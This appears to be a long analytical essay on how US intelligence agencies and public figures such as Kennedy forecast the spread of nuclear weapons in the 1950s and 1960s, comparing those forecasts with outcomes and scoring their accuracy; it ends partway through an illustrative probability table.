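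West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and breaking the promise would have divided the country, angered its allies and provoked Moscow. But its federal and state governments had spent about $385 million on civil nuclear energy between 1956 and 1962, and the German atomic energy commission had recommended another $625 million for the next five years. The analysts saw no sign of a plan to build a bomb, but they wrote that West Germany would soon be close to being able to make one if the money paid for large reactors and separation plants.

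Sweden was the hardest country to predict. The analysts called its eventual choice uncertain and thought it would probably depend on how far nuclear weapons spread elsewhere and what that meant for Swedish neutrality.

The forecast that later writers quote most often comes from this estimate. The analysts wrote in paragraph 49 that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years". They repeated the forecast in October 1964, according to Burr. The 1963 forecast was not conditional on a test ban or any other treaty, although the analysts discussed treaties at length and thought these would restrain some governments.

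The agencies also expected more countries to take their civil nuclear programmes "right up to the threshold" of making weapons, as Sweden and India appeared to be doing. These programmes could supply energy or boost industry while shortening the time needed to build a bomb. The agencies therefore predicted that the ability to make nuclear weapons would spread faster than the weapons themselves.

### What a bomb would cost

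In 1961 the agencies put what they called "the initiation fee for the nuclear club" at roughly $200 million, including a few crude weapons and aircraft to carry them. In 1963 they estimated that a first explosion would cost $140–180 million, plus running costs of $20–30 million a year. Half of the initial cost would go to basic research facilities, $30–40 million to weapons research and manufacture, and $40–50 million to materials and plutonium production.

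At 1963 prices, a fall by the factor of two to five that McNamara mentioned would have cut the initial cost to between $28 million and $90 million. Cheaper plutonium alone could not have done this, because materials and plutonium together made up little more than a quarter of the total.

The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, might have lowered the cost. West German scientists were already working on it. According to the State Department's text of the 1961 estimate, centrifuges would use less electricity than existing methods, suit small-scale production and be easier to hide. The analysts thought this would let more countries afford a bomb, though probably no sooner than the dates in the timetable. They did not expect a breakthrough to change costs significantly within the next several years. McNamara was looking further ahead, to the years after 1973, so the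 two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other.

The minimal figures also made becoming a nuclear power look cheaper than it was. A programme to make fifteen to thirty bombs a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it connected with weapons. In 1961 the agencies had expected French nuclear spending to average about $400 million a year up to 1965. By 1963 they expected the military part alone to average about $870 million a year from 1963 to 1966.

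The French strategic force, including aircraft and missiles, could take 40 to 60 per cent of the defence budget by the late 1960s. According to the CIA, such costs would be enough to dissuade most European states, which would also see little use in a token force. Britain's decision not to develop its own strategic missile gave them another reason for caution. A government could afford $150 million for a first explosion and still decide that it could not afford the force it would need afterwards.

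### After the Chinese test

On 30 July 1963, days after negotiators had agreed the limited test ban, the CIA told the military chiefs that the treaty would be a political and psychological deterrent to most newcomers, except China, France and Israel. It said India would sign but would come under strong pressure to build a bomb once China had tested one, and "particularly after Nehru is gone" (quoted in Lavoy). Nehru died in May 1964, and China tested a bomb on 16 October.

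Five days after the Chinese test, the agencies judged the chances "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within the next few years. In 1963 they had thought, on balance, that a Chinese test alone would not lead India to do so. They remained doubtful about the other candidates. They put the chance of a Swedish bomb at less than even because public opposition had grown along with technical ability. They also thought the odds were against a Japanese bomb and that West Germany was unlikely to build one.

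Thomas Hughes, head of intelligence at the State Department, had asked for the new estimate in April because of new information about India and Israel and possible developments in Sweden. His draft questions covered secret programmes and new technologies that might make a bomb easier to build. The Chinese test probably sped up the work, but the agencies did not conclude from the test that a general rush to build nuclear weapons had begun.

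US analysts' forecasts for Israel became less accurate in these years. In 1961 they wrote that Israel might already have decided to build a bomb, and in June 1963 that it would probably try. But in October 1964 they wrote that its leaders "probably have not yet decided", partly because they believed Israel had no plant for separating plutonium. They estimated that it would take two years to build one and two more to prepare a bomb for aircraft. A CIA paper of 3 December said that Israel had probably decided against nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive.

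Burr contrasts this with Avner Cohen's research on the Israeli programme. Cohen found that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had made the basic decisions to develop a weapons capability in 1962 and that Israel had two nuclear weapons on the eve of the June 1967 war. So the agencies grew more doubtful about an Israeli bomb after Israel had made its main decisions. By January 1966 their doubts had eased somewhat. They reported that Israel had imported and stockpiled enough unsafeguarded uranium for a few weapons, but they still believed it had not made any.

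The January 1966 estimate came out in the month Beaton's pessimistic paperback was due. According to Lavoy, the agencies thought only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want nuclear weapons over the next decade, but that each would need "substantial outside help". The National Security Archive also lists Australia, Switzerland, Taiwan and Indonesia as possible candidates. The analysts judged that West Germany would almost certainly not build a bomb, though Washington had worried for a decade that it might.

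They also considered the "snowball effect", the influence that one or two new nuclear powers might have on other governments. In late 1965, for example, the State Department's analysts wrote that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would probably want one too and would turn for help to China, India's other adversary. China might promise protection or provide technical aid, fissile material or even finished weapons. This chain reaction was narrower than the one Healey had imagined, which ran from Europe through Africa and Asia.

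### How far Kennedy went beyond the estimates

Lavoy writes that Kennedy based his public warning on McNamara's memorandum. This is plausible, since the memorandum called a test ban "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for limiting the number of nuclear powers, and Kennedy also tied his forecast to the test-ban talks. But McNamara's table does not support most of Kennedy's numbers.

If all eight countries with definite timings had built a bomb, there would have been twelve nuclear powers, including the existing four. Kennedy's forecast of ten by 1970 was therefore possible, but only if six of the eight decided soon to build one. At least two of those six would have had to come from the four countries whose motivation McNamara rated low or very low. Fifteen by 1975 would have required all eight, plus three countries for which he gave either no timing or more than ten years.

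Even if all nineteen countries in the table had built a bomb, they would have brought the number of nuclear powers to only twenty-two, counting the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. That total includes three Soviet allies that Moscow was preventing from building a bomb. To reach Kennedy's upper figure of twenty-five, one has to assume, based on McNamara's remark about falling costs, that lower costs would lead many more countries to build one before the end of the 1970s.

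The agencies' expectations were lower still. The 1961 estimate, available when Kennedy spoke, listed only France, possibly Israel, and perhaps Sweden and India as countries outside the communist world that might have usable weapons by 1971. Adding China, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain makes eight at most. In June 1963 the agencies expected China to succeed in building a weapon and Israel to try, which would have made six nuclear powers by 1973 if both succeeded. The June estimate came after Kennedy's warning in March, but it shows that the agencies did not come to share his view.

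Kennedy's condition does not explain the difference, because the agencies ruled out widespread proliferation while the test-ban talks were deadlocked and did not assume the talks would succeed.

The agencies also expected less damage than Kennedy did, partly because they foresaw only a few new nuclear forces while he had been imagining many more. They judged that these forces would "almost certainly not upset global power relations", but would strain alliances and raise the risk of accidents and of local crises that drew in the superpowers.

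The CIA text comes closest to Kennedy's warning in its passage on civil nuclear programmes. The analysts wrote that more countries would soon have everything they needed for a bomb, so the number with weapons could rise rapidly if the restraints on their governments "cease to be effective". They did not estimate how many countries might acquire weapons or by when.

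## How many nuclear states emerged, and how accurate were the forecasts?

Kennedy had warned of ten nuclear states by 1970, the first date in his forecast. By the end of that year, five countries had tested a nuclear weapon and a sixth, Israel, had built one without announcing it. Only China had first tested a weapon after Kennedy's news conference. Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates the later first tests to 1974 for India, 1998 for Pakistan and 2006 for North Korea.

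The usual total for 1975 is seven, which is generous to the forecasters because it counts India for its explosion in May 1974 and Israel for its weapons. Applying either standard to every country gives six. India had no arsenal in 1975, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) says it decided to build one only in 1989 and could probably deliver a weapon from about 1990. Even by the generous count, there were never more than seven nuclear powers in the 1970s. Kennedy's figure for 1975 was fifteen or twenty, and he thought as many as twenty-five possible during the decade.

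Kennedy expected eleven to sixteen new nuclear powers by 1975, and there were three: China, Israel and India. His forecast of newcomers was therefore too high by a factor of about four or five. Comparing totals reduces the factor to two or three, because the totals include the four countries that were already nuclear powers when he spoke. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap the partial test ban of 1963 caused.

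### Why today's nine is the wrong comparison

Kennedy's forecast was for 1975, when seven states had nuclear weapons, so his lower figure of fifteen was eight too high. Writers often compare his numbers with today's total instead, which makes the error look smaller. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Fifteen is only six more than that, but Pakistan first tested 23 years after Kennedy's date and North Korea 31 years after it.

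Today's figure also leaves out countries that once had nuclear weapons and gave them up. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. These countries had not built the weapons, and Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles. All three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreeing not to have nuclear weapons, and had sent the last warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Whether they were ever nuclear powers depends on whether a country must control the weapons on its territory to count as one. Adding all four countries to today's nine gives thirteen that have built or inherited nuclear weapons, two fewer than Kennedy's lower figure for 1975.

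In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts ten states that have acquired deliverable nuclear weapons, today's nine plus South Africa. Seven more started weapons programmes but never acquired such weapons, and another fourteen only explored the idea. Kennedy's figure of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975 is therefore close to the number of states that have ever tried to build a bomb, which is seventeen.

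### The public and secret numbers compared

The table below compares the forecasts that gave or implied a total with the outcome. The last column counts Israel from 1967 and India from 1974.

| Forecast | For | Nuclear powers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| US agencies, September 1961 | 1971 | 8 at most | 6 |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | 1975 | 5, or 7 with India and Israel | 7 |
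| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| US agencies, June 1963 | 1973 | 6, if China and Israel both succeeded | 6 |

Kennedy's figures were all at least four too high. The other three forecasts, which were based on what governments wanted as well as what they could build, were within two states of the actual number. The intelligence agencies had some luck with their 1963 forecast, since India exploded its device less than a year after the ten-year forecast period ended. Yusuf found a similar pattern in projections made over six decades. Most were too pessimistic, and independent experts overestimated proliferation more than the intelligence agencies did.

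The lists of capable countries need a different test, because a country that could have built a bomb but chose not to does not contradict them. They can still be judged by how well they indicated which countries would build one. The National Planning Association's 1960 study put twelve countries in its first group, and three of them, France, China and India, built nuclear weapons. None of the eight countries in the second group did, and South Africa was the only one of the six in the third group that did. The study did not list Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Beaton's 1966 list of eight possible newcomers between 1975 and 1985 included two countries that eventually built a bomb, Pakistan and South Africa.

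### Miller's test of the secret estimates

A handful of totals is too few to show whether the intelligence agencies were skilled or lucky, so the political scientist Nicholas Miller scored their judgements individually. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), he assessed close to 200 judgements about foreign countries' nuclear intentions from American National Intelligence Estimates made between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 per cent were correct.

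Miller explains his rules in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. Each judgement describes an event, and the analysts' wording implies a probability that it would happen within a certain time, normally ten years. Miller counted a judgement as correct if the analysts gave the event odds of more than 50 per cent and it happened, or less than 50 per cent and it did not. If they wrote that a country would probably start a weapons programme, for example, and it did not do so within ten years, the forecast was a false positive. He used Singh and Way's dates to decide which states had pursued weapons, and when.

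The results changed abruptly between 1958 and 1960. Miller's appendix gives the percentages up to 1963, and the last row of the table below is calculated from his totals.

| Year of estimate | Testable judgements | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| 1958 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 33 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 26 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| 1964 and 1966 | 61 | 53 | 87% |

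Most of the early errors were false alarms. In 1957–58, the agencies predicted proliferation 32 times and were right 44 per cent of the time. They made only 11 predictions that a state would refrain, and 64 per cent of those were right. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 84 per cent of their 51 predictions of proliferation and 88 per cent of their 105 predictions of restraint.

The agencies' errors also changed direction. Of their 22 errors in 1957–58, 18 were predictions of proliferation. Of their 21 errors in 1960–66, only eight were predictions of proliferation, and in the other 13 the agencies expected restraint but the state sought weapons. On this evidence, American intelligence by the 1960s no longer tended to overpredict proliferation and, if anything, slightly underpredicted it.

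In 1957–58, the intelligence agencies' forecasts were less accurate than simply predicting in every case that the state would not seek weapons. That rule would have been right 25 times out of 43, while the agencies were right 21 times. In 1960–66 the agencies did better than the rule, with 135 correct forecasts out of 156 compared with the 100 it would have produced.

Miller's result depends little on whose dates he used. With Bleek's dates instead of Singh and Way's, the share of correct judgements rises from 49 per cent in the 1950s to 83 per cent in the 1960s. He also scored a 1974 estimate to see whether the agencies became less accurate once the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave governments a reason to hide their programmes. In that estimate, 89 per cent of their judgements were correct.

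### A Brier score worked by hand

The percentage of correct forecasts counts a wrong "probably" the same as a wrong "certainly", although the second is the worse mistake. The Brier score penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

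Miller's appendix lists 42 of the 43 judgements from 1957–58 by their probability, which is enough to work out the score.

| Stated probability | Judgements | Came true | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 17 | 6 | 6.5625 |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 0.9125 |
| 100% | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 16.0175 |

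In the 75 per cent row, six events happened and eleven did not. For each event that happened, the gap was 1 minus 0.75, or 0.25, which squares to 0.0625, so the six add 0.375. For each that did not, the gap was 0.75, which squares to 0.5625, so the eleven add 6.1875. The row's sum is 6.5625. Dividing the total for all rows, 16.0175, by 42 gives a Brier score of 0.38.

That is clearly worse than the 0.25 the agencies would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Half of the total comes from eight judgements that the analysts treated as certain but got wrong. The same calculation for 152 judgements from 1960–66 gives 0.12. In those years, 29 of the 31 events that the analysts treated as certain happened.

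The faults of the 1957–58 forecasts are common. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. The general public is often overconfident too. The good scores of the 1960s are therefore the more surprising part of Miller's record.

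### What the scores leave out

Miller scored judgements about intentions, that is, whether a state was seeking or would seek nuclear weapons. Most of these judgements did not include a forecast of how many states would succeed or when. Analysts can be right about what a government wants and still be decades off about when it will have an arsenal. In October 1964, for example, the agencies thought India could have about a dozen weapons ready for use from aircraft by 1970. According to Bollfrass, such an arsenal took another two decades to appear. Miller's score of about 85 per cent therefore cannot be compared with Kennedy's forecast of fifteen or twenty nuclear states.

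Bollfrass also excluded about a fifth of the judgements because the analysts had written "could", "might" or "possibly", which no outcome can contradict. According to the appendix, these vague judgements made up 25 per cent of the total in 1957 and 15 per cent in 1966, with no steady trend between, so the agencies did not improve their record by becoming vaguer. He suggests that frequently discussing what governments could do with their reactors may still have alarmed policymakers more than the individual judgements warranted. A president who read that eight countries could build a bomb might remember the number but forget why most of them would not.

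The 199 judgements are also not all independent. West Germany and Japan account for twenty each, and an agency that changed its mind about Japan once would get credit for it again in every later estimate. An intelligence officer raised a broader objection in the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*. He guessed that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements and that the great majority were right, but most were minor statements included as background to something more contentious. Miller avoids the worst of this problem by scoring only judgements about nuclear intentions, but still counts a correct forecast that Norway would not build a bomb as much as a correct forecast about China.

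### Did the agencies usually overestimate?

Other researchers have been harsher than Miller. In a 2014 article, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found that the United States overestimated nuclear programmes more often than it underestimated them. An earlier version of their work, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the intelligence. Koch's magazine article on Montgomery's research, *Weapons grade*, reports that he told a London conference in 2010 that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the sixteen cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

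These findings conflict with Miller's less than they appear to. Montgomery and Mount asked how far a programme had got, while Miller asked whether a government wanted one. Their cases run from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and they count each country once, so both sides could be right if the fifty-odd years outside Miller's decade differed from it. They also chose only states thought to have tried to build a bomb. This leaves out correct forecasts of restraint, as well as the countries most relevant to Kennedy's error, which many people expected to build a bomb but which never started.

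Bollfrass compared American, British and West German estimates of India's and Argentina's nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. He chose these countries because their nuclear intentions and capabilities were ambiguous and shifted over time. Both were interested in "peaceful" nuclear explosions, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had a regional rival. India eventually built an arsenal, but Argentina did not and probably never intended to.

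Clear overestimates were a minority in both cases. Analysts usually described a country's existing facilities accurately but had much more trouble predicting what its leaders would do next. They were more likely to overestimate India when they thought it was in a nuclear race with China or Pakistan. But in the early 1970s, their focus on China led them to underestimate India, because they did not expect it to act without a new Chinese threat. They also assumed that India would not use plutonium from its Canadian-supplied reactor in an explosion.

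American analysts came close in August 1972, when they put the chance at "roughly even" that India would test a device within several years and call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to India and gave no warning of its May 1974 test. Afterwards, the agencies overestimated India's interest in an arsenal, which Bollfrass attributes partly to their expectation of an arms race and partly to embarrassment at having missed the test. They mostly judged Argentina's intentions reasonably well but failed to report a secret uranium enrichment plant there before it became public in 1983.

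Some of these judgements are hard to score. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the British equivalent of the American estimates, predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India exploded its device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but it would have been little help to a minister who relied on it. Researchers can get different accuracy rates from the same documents depending on whether they count it as a success or a failure.

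In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science website, Bollfrass reported figures that show the opposite tendency from Montgomery and Mount's. He compared American, British, and West and East German intelligence during the Cold War and calculated that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that since the 1960s the agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The choice of cases and the counting of estimates instead of countries may explain part of the disagreement, but a ratio of ten to one is too large to attribute to these differences with any confidence. Whether the agencies overestimated or underestimated progress on average remains disputed. However, none of these studies finds that American intelligence in the early 1960s expected anything like fifteen or twenty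 nuclear powers.

### The correction came before Kennedy's warning

In Miller's figures, accuracy rises sharply between the estimates of July 1958 and September 1960. The agencies had therefore been forecasting well for two and a half years by the time of Kennedy's news conference in March 1963. Of the 68 testable judgements in their 1960 and 1961 estimates, 59 were right.

The agencies' forecasts improved even for the same countries, so easier cases were not the only reason for the change. In the 1950s the agencies had wrongly credited Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany with an intention to proliferate at least twice each. In the 1960s they judged the same seven much more accurately. The leap came while Eisenhower was still president, so it cannot be explained by the higher priority Kennedy and Johnson gave proliferation, or by the limited test ban, which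 came three years later. New leadership does not explain it either, since eight of the thirteen members of the Board of National Estimates in 1957 were still there in 1958 and the same number in 1960, while accuracy rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

Better photographs from Corona spy satellites, which the United States introduced in 1959, are a more plausible cause. But the satellites' nuclear targets were places such as China, India and Israel, while most of the improvement was in forecasts about European allies and Japan, and forecasts about Israel became less accurate.

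Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. In 1958 they had made certain countries priorities for collecting more intelligence, and their Brier score for these countries improved from 0.52 in 1957–58 to 0.065 in 1960–66. For the rest, the improvement was small and statistically uncertain. The priority countries had the most room for improvement, so part of the gain might have come anyway, but that would not explain why their later score was better than the average for all countries. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* also cites a "validity study" of the 1958 estimate that the CIA wrote in 1960. In January 1961 the government's atomic intelligence committee reviewed its failure to detect Israel's programme in time, and called for full reporting on the political motives of possible newcomers.

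Miller also compared the agencies' accounts of Japan and West Germany with what historians later found, to check whether the agencies had been right for good reasons, and they mostly had. On Japan, the analysts recognised the cost of a bomb, the value of the American alliance, and the attraction of keeping the option open without starting a programme. But they gave too much weight to Japanese public opposition to nuclear weapons, so part of their reasoning was wrong even in the years when their forecasts were accurate.

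Kennedy had more accurate forecasts available than the one he gave. The agencies' 1961 estimate suggested there would be at most eight nuclear powers by 1971. Eighteen months later, Kennedy told reporters there might be ten by 1970.

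## Why did forecasters expect too many nuclear states?

American intelligence agencies predicted far too much proliferation in 1957 and 1958 but had largely stopped doing so by September 1960. Public forecasters, including Kennedy and later Beaton, kept giving high numbers after that. Any explanation of the error has to fit this whole record, and several of the usual ones fit only part of it.

### Ability taken for intention

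The most common explanation is that forecasters counted the states able to build a bomb and assumed that those states would want one. Yusuf attributes the early pessimism partly to a focus on technology rather than intent, and finds that the most pessimistic writers seldom distinguished between the two. Healey stated the assumption outright when he wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb.

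Ranking countries by ability inflated the total and also directed attention to the wrong countries. The 1957 intelligence estimate listed Canada, France and Sweden as able to produce weapons within a decade from their own resources. It ranked China, Israel and Australia much lower, as countries that would need major foreign help to acquire even one weapon in that time. Canada and Sweden never built a bomb. China tested one in 1964 after receiving Soviet help, and Israel, which had received French help, had a usable weapon by May 1967, just inside the decade.

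Jonas Schneider, a nuclear policy researcher in Zurich, suggests why forecasters expected too many nuclear states in a chapter of Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020). He reviewed twelve declassified American estimates from 1957 to 1991, counting only statements specific enough to be proved wrong. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would seek or acquire weapons. Three, all from the 1960s, slightly underestimated the number, and in one the errors cancelled out.

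Every estimate treated capability and intent separately. But according to Schneider, when analysts had no good evidence of what a government wanted, they inferred its intent from its reactors and laboratories. As a result, the forecasts included countries whose governments did not want a bomb. The expected timetable was also shorter, because a list of facilities does not show how difficult it is to run a weapons programme.

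Secrecy made it hard for forecasters to know whether a government would build a nuclear weapon, but so did indecision within governments. Some officials may press for a weapon while others resist, and until they decide, even a well-placed spy cannot learn the outcome.

Events between 1958 and 1960 fit this account well. In its post-mortem on the 1958 estimate, the US Intelligence Board complained that reporting on the political side of foreign nuclear decisions "could be more full than it now is". In December the State Department asked its missions abroad for more of this reporting. Most of the countries were allies or friendly industrial states, where Americans had plenty of people to talk to. By 1960 the agencies could report with confidence that neither the West German nor the Swedish government had plans for a bomb, although both countries were at least as able to build one as in 1958.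 Miller likewise concludes that the agencies improved by learning from their early failures.

India was harder to forecast because American analysts knew its reactors well but had a poor understanding of its leaders' thinking. In 1964 and 1966 they predicted an Indian weapons programme. Schneider notes that they cited no actual shift in Delhi, only internal pressures that they expected to grow. He counts both forecasts as overestimates because India did not build an arsenal in the following decade. The analysts seem less mistaken if one gives more weight to India's nuclear explosion of 1974.

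The theory's weak point is that the released estimates contain the analysts' conclusions but little of their reasoning, as Schneider acknowledges. His best direct evidence is a 1985 National Intelligence Council review of why recent estimates had been too high. The reviewers found that predictions "tended to be driven by straight-line projections" of factors such as how soon a country would have enough fissile material. Because they were discussing later estimates, their finding supports the theory for 1957 only by analogy.

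Public forecasters' lack of embassy reports only partly excuses their errors. Beaton and Maddox also had no secret sources in 1962, yet they described the mood in ten countries accurately enough to expect restraint from most of them.

### Cheap bombs and expensive forces

McNamara had suggested that cheaper bombs could bring many more nuclear powers. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator later generalized this reasoning, claiming that, as the cost falls, "there will be new nuclear states unless new policies increase this cost" (quoted in Pelopidas, *The Oracles of Proliferation*, 2011). On this view, cost is the main thing keeping governments from building nuclear weapons.

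Forecasters who reasoned this way were usually thinking of the price of a first explosion. By the end of 1962, France had spent roughly ten times the American estimate of that price on its weapons programme and still had no bomber force.

McNamara's table also gave separate estimates for a first nuclear test and for deliverable weapons. In Lavoy's reproduction, Canada was one to two years from a first test, six years from a weapon for aircraft and seven years from one for an intermediate-range missile. For Sweden, the estimates were two to three, five and eight years. The National Planning Association's study had left delivery out of its estimate of a bomb's cost. According to Yusuf, by 1962 Christopher Hohenemser, one of the study's three authors, was pointing to the prohibitive cost of long-range delivery systems.

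Public forecasts left out these costs, which helps to explain why they differed from the secret ones. The agencies estimated the cost of whole nuclear forces and expected most European governments to decide against building them. But cost is a poor guide to which states build bombs. China, Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. Canada, Sweden and West Germany were rich and did not, and a lower cost would not have changed Canada's decision.

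Building a bomb also probably did not become easier in practice. Pelopidas reports that weapons projects failed more often as the technology spread, and that the recent successes took longer than earlier ones. Later candidates were often poorer and faced tighter export controls, so McNamara may still have been right about the cost of the equipment. But the longer times show that he could not predict the number of new nuclear states from a fall in that cost alone.

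### One bomb leading to another

Healey's idea of a chain reaction gained official backing after China's test. In January 1965 a committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, reported to President Lyndon Johnson on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members warned that if India and Japan responded to China by building their own bombs, Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, West Germany and others would follow. The CIA had given the committee a much less alarming briefing paper.

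Japan, Egypt and West Germany never built a bomb. Israel did, but its programme was under way years before China tested. India exploded a device ten years after China, and Pakistan followed India. This chain ran between neighbours that had fought each other, much as the State Department's analysts had described it in 1965.

Pelopidas uses Egypt as his main case against chain reactions. Egypt began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, partly to guard against Israel. By the early 1970s Israel's programme was better known, Egypt had lost the 1967 war, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser had publicly denied having a Soviet nuclear guarantee. Yet Egypt gave up trying to build a bomb, when the chain-reaction theory implies it should have hurried to build one.

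Lavoy reports that Nasser asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms and that both refused. Israel's programme did, then, make Egypt want a bomb, but Egypt had no supplier and lacked the means to make its own. Forecasters who predicted long chains of proliferation tended not to consider that a state might not want a bomb in response to a rival's programme, or might be unable to get one.

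A new nuclear power can also make the next one less likely. According to Yusuf, Beaton and Maddox were among the first to argue that nuclear weapons would bring less prestige and political leverage as more states acquired them, which would give other states less reason to do so.

There is direct evidence that expecting a chain of proliferation led analysts to overestimate the risk. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that, in the cases of India and Argentina, intelligence agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk unless they anticipated an arms race. The finding rests on only two countries, but it links the error to a specific belief, which most of the other explanations do not.

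### The word "proliferation"

Pelopidas traces part of the pessimism to vocabulary. An earlier term for the spread of nuclear weapons was "dissemination". In April 1961 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter called it "proliferation". The word came from biology, where it had meant cells multiplying by budding or division since the 1860s and had been associated with cancer since the early twentieth century.

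Pelopidas argues that the word "proliferation", which also describes how cells multiply, suggests that the bomb spreads by itself, that each case brings on the next, and that only outside intervention can stop it. He contrasts this picture with what states did. On the most pessimistic count he found, 39 states had ever engaged in nuclear weapons activity, about a fifth of the members of the United Nations. By his estimate, 28 of them had abandoned their ambitions and only ten had succeeded. More states gave up after acquiring a research reactor than before, the opposite of what one would expect if having the technology made states want the bomb.

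That is good evidence against the picture, but the word "proliferation" probably did not cause the early forecasts, because the intelligence estimates of 1957 and 1958, the National Planning Association's study and Healey's pamphlet all came before April 1961. The agencies first put the word in the title of one of these estimates in June 1963, and it did not mislead them, since that estimate ruled out widespread proliferation for ten years.

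Pelopidas does not claim that the metaphor was the only source of the belief in inevitable spread. He is more convincing on why the belief lasted. He argues that experts remember the states that surprised them by building a bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by not building one. When South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence officials stayed suspicious long after international inspections had ended.

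### Reasons to warn loudly

Most of the public forecasters had political aims. Kennedy wanted a test ban and Healey wanted international arms control, and a high forecast helped both of them make their case. When Kennedy spoke in March 1963, he had seen McNamara's ratings of each country's motivation but mentioned none of them. Yusuf thinks this omission heightened the fears of independent experts. Kennedy made his boldest forecast in October 1960, as a candidate attacking his opponent's administration.

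All this fits the idea that politicians exaggerate to get their way, but it does not show that Kennedy doubted his own warning. McNamara raised the prospect of many more nuclear powers in a secret memorandum, which was not meant to sway the public. The memorandum is not neutral evidence, because he too was arguing for a test ban, but it does suggest that both men were privately worried about the danger Kennedy described.

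The explanation fits the intelligence agencies poorly. In his survey, Yusuf found no sign that they adjusted their estimates to suit government policy. After December 1960 they also had a reason to predict more bombs, since they had failed to detect Israel's programme in time and this would have been an easy way to protect themselves from blame. But their errors in the 1960s leaned slightly towards predicting too few. Inflated forecasts of Soviet forces gave the American security establishment a rationale for a larger arsenal than deterrence required, but it is hard to see which agency would have gained as much from predicting a Swedish bomb.

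### Few cases to learn from

In March 1963 forecasters had only four nuclear powers to study. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been major allies in the war against Germany and Japan, and the fourth was France. Forecasters could easily find a rule that fitted all four, such as Healey's rule about temptation, but they had few cases to test it on. States that could have built a bomb but had not were harder to count, because not building one is not a dated event, and any of these states might start the following year.

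Simply extrapolating from the past rate would have predicted the number of nuclear powers surprisingly well. Four states had tested nuclear weapons in the nearly eighteen years since July 1945, or about one every four and a half years. At that pace, there would be just under six nuclear powers by the end of 1970 and about seven by the end of 1975, which is what happened. Kennedy's figure of ten by 1970 required new nuclear powers to appear three to four times as fast as before.

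That result was partly luck. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times the observed one, or about one to six newcomers in the next ten years. Ten nuclear powers by 1973 was therefore at the edge of what past experience allowed. To predict fifteen or twenty by 1975, forecasters needed a reason to think the pace was about to speed up, and the reasons they gave were falling costs and chain reactions among states.

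Decades of additional data have helped later researchers less than one might hope. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) criticises their studies. The start and end dates of weapons programmes are ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether different dates would change their findings. India, for example, could count as a nuclear state from 1974, when it exploded a device, or from around 1990, when it could probably deliver a weapon. When a data set contains only about ten successes, moving one by sixteen years can change the result. The researchers' models also leave out influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and often use poor measures of the influences they include.

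### Counting McNamara's eight states

McNamara's table can be used to measure how far forecasters erred by mistaking the ability to build a bomb for the intention to build one. If all eight countries he put within ten years of a first test had built bombs, there would have been twelve nuclear powers.

The alternative is to give each country a probability of building a bomb by 1973 and add the probabilities up. The sum is the expected number of new nuclear states, meaning the average if the decade could be run many times. The probabilities below are illustrative and are not McNamara's, though they follow the order of his ratings.

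| Country | Motivation (McNamara) | Illustrative probability | Nuclear weapons by 1973? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High | 0.95 | Yes |
| Israel | Moderate to high | 0.60 | Yes |
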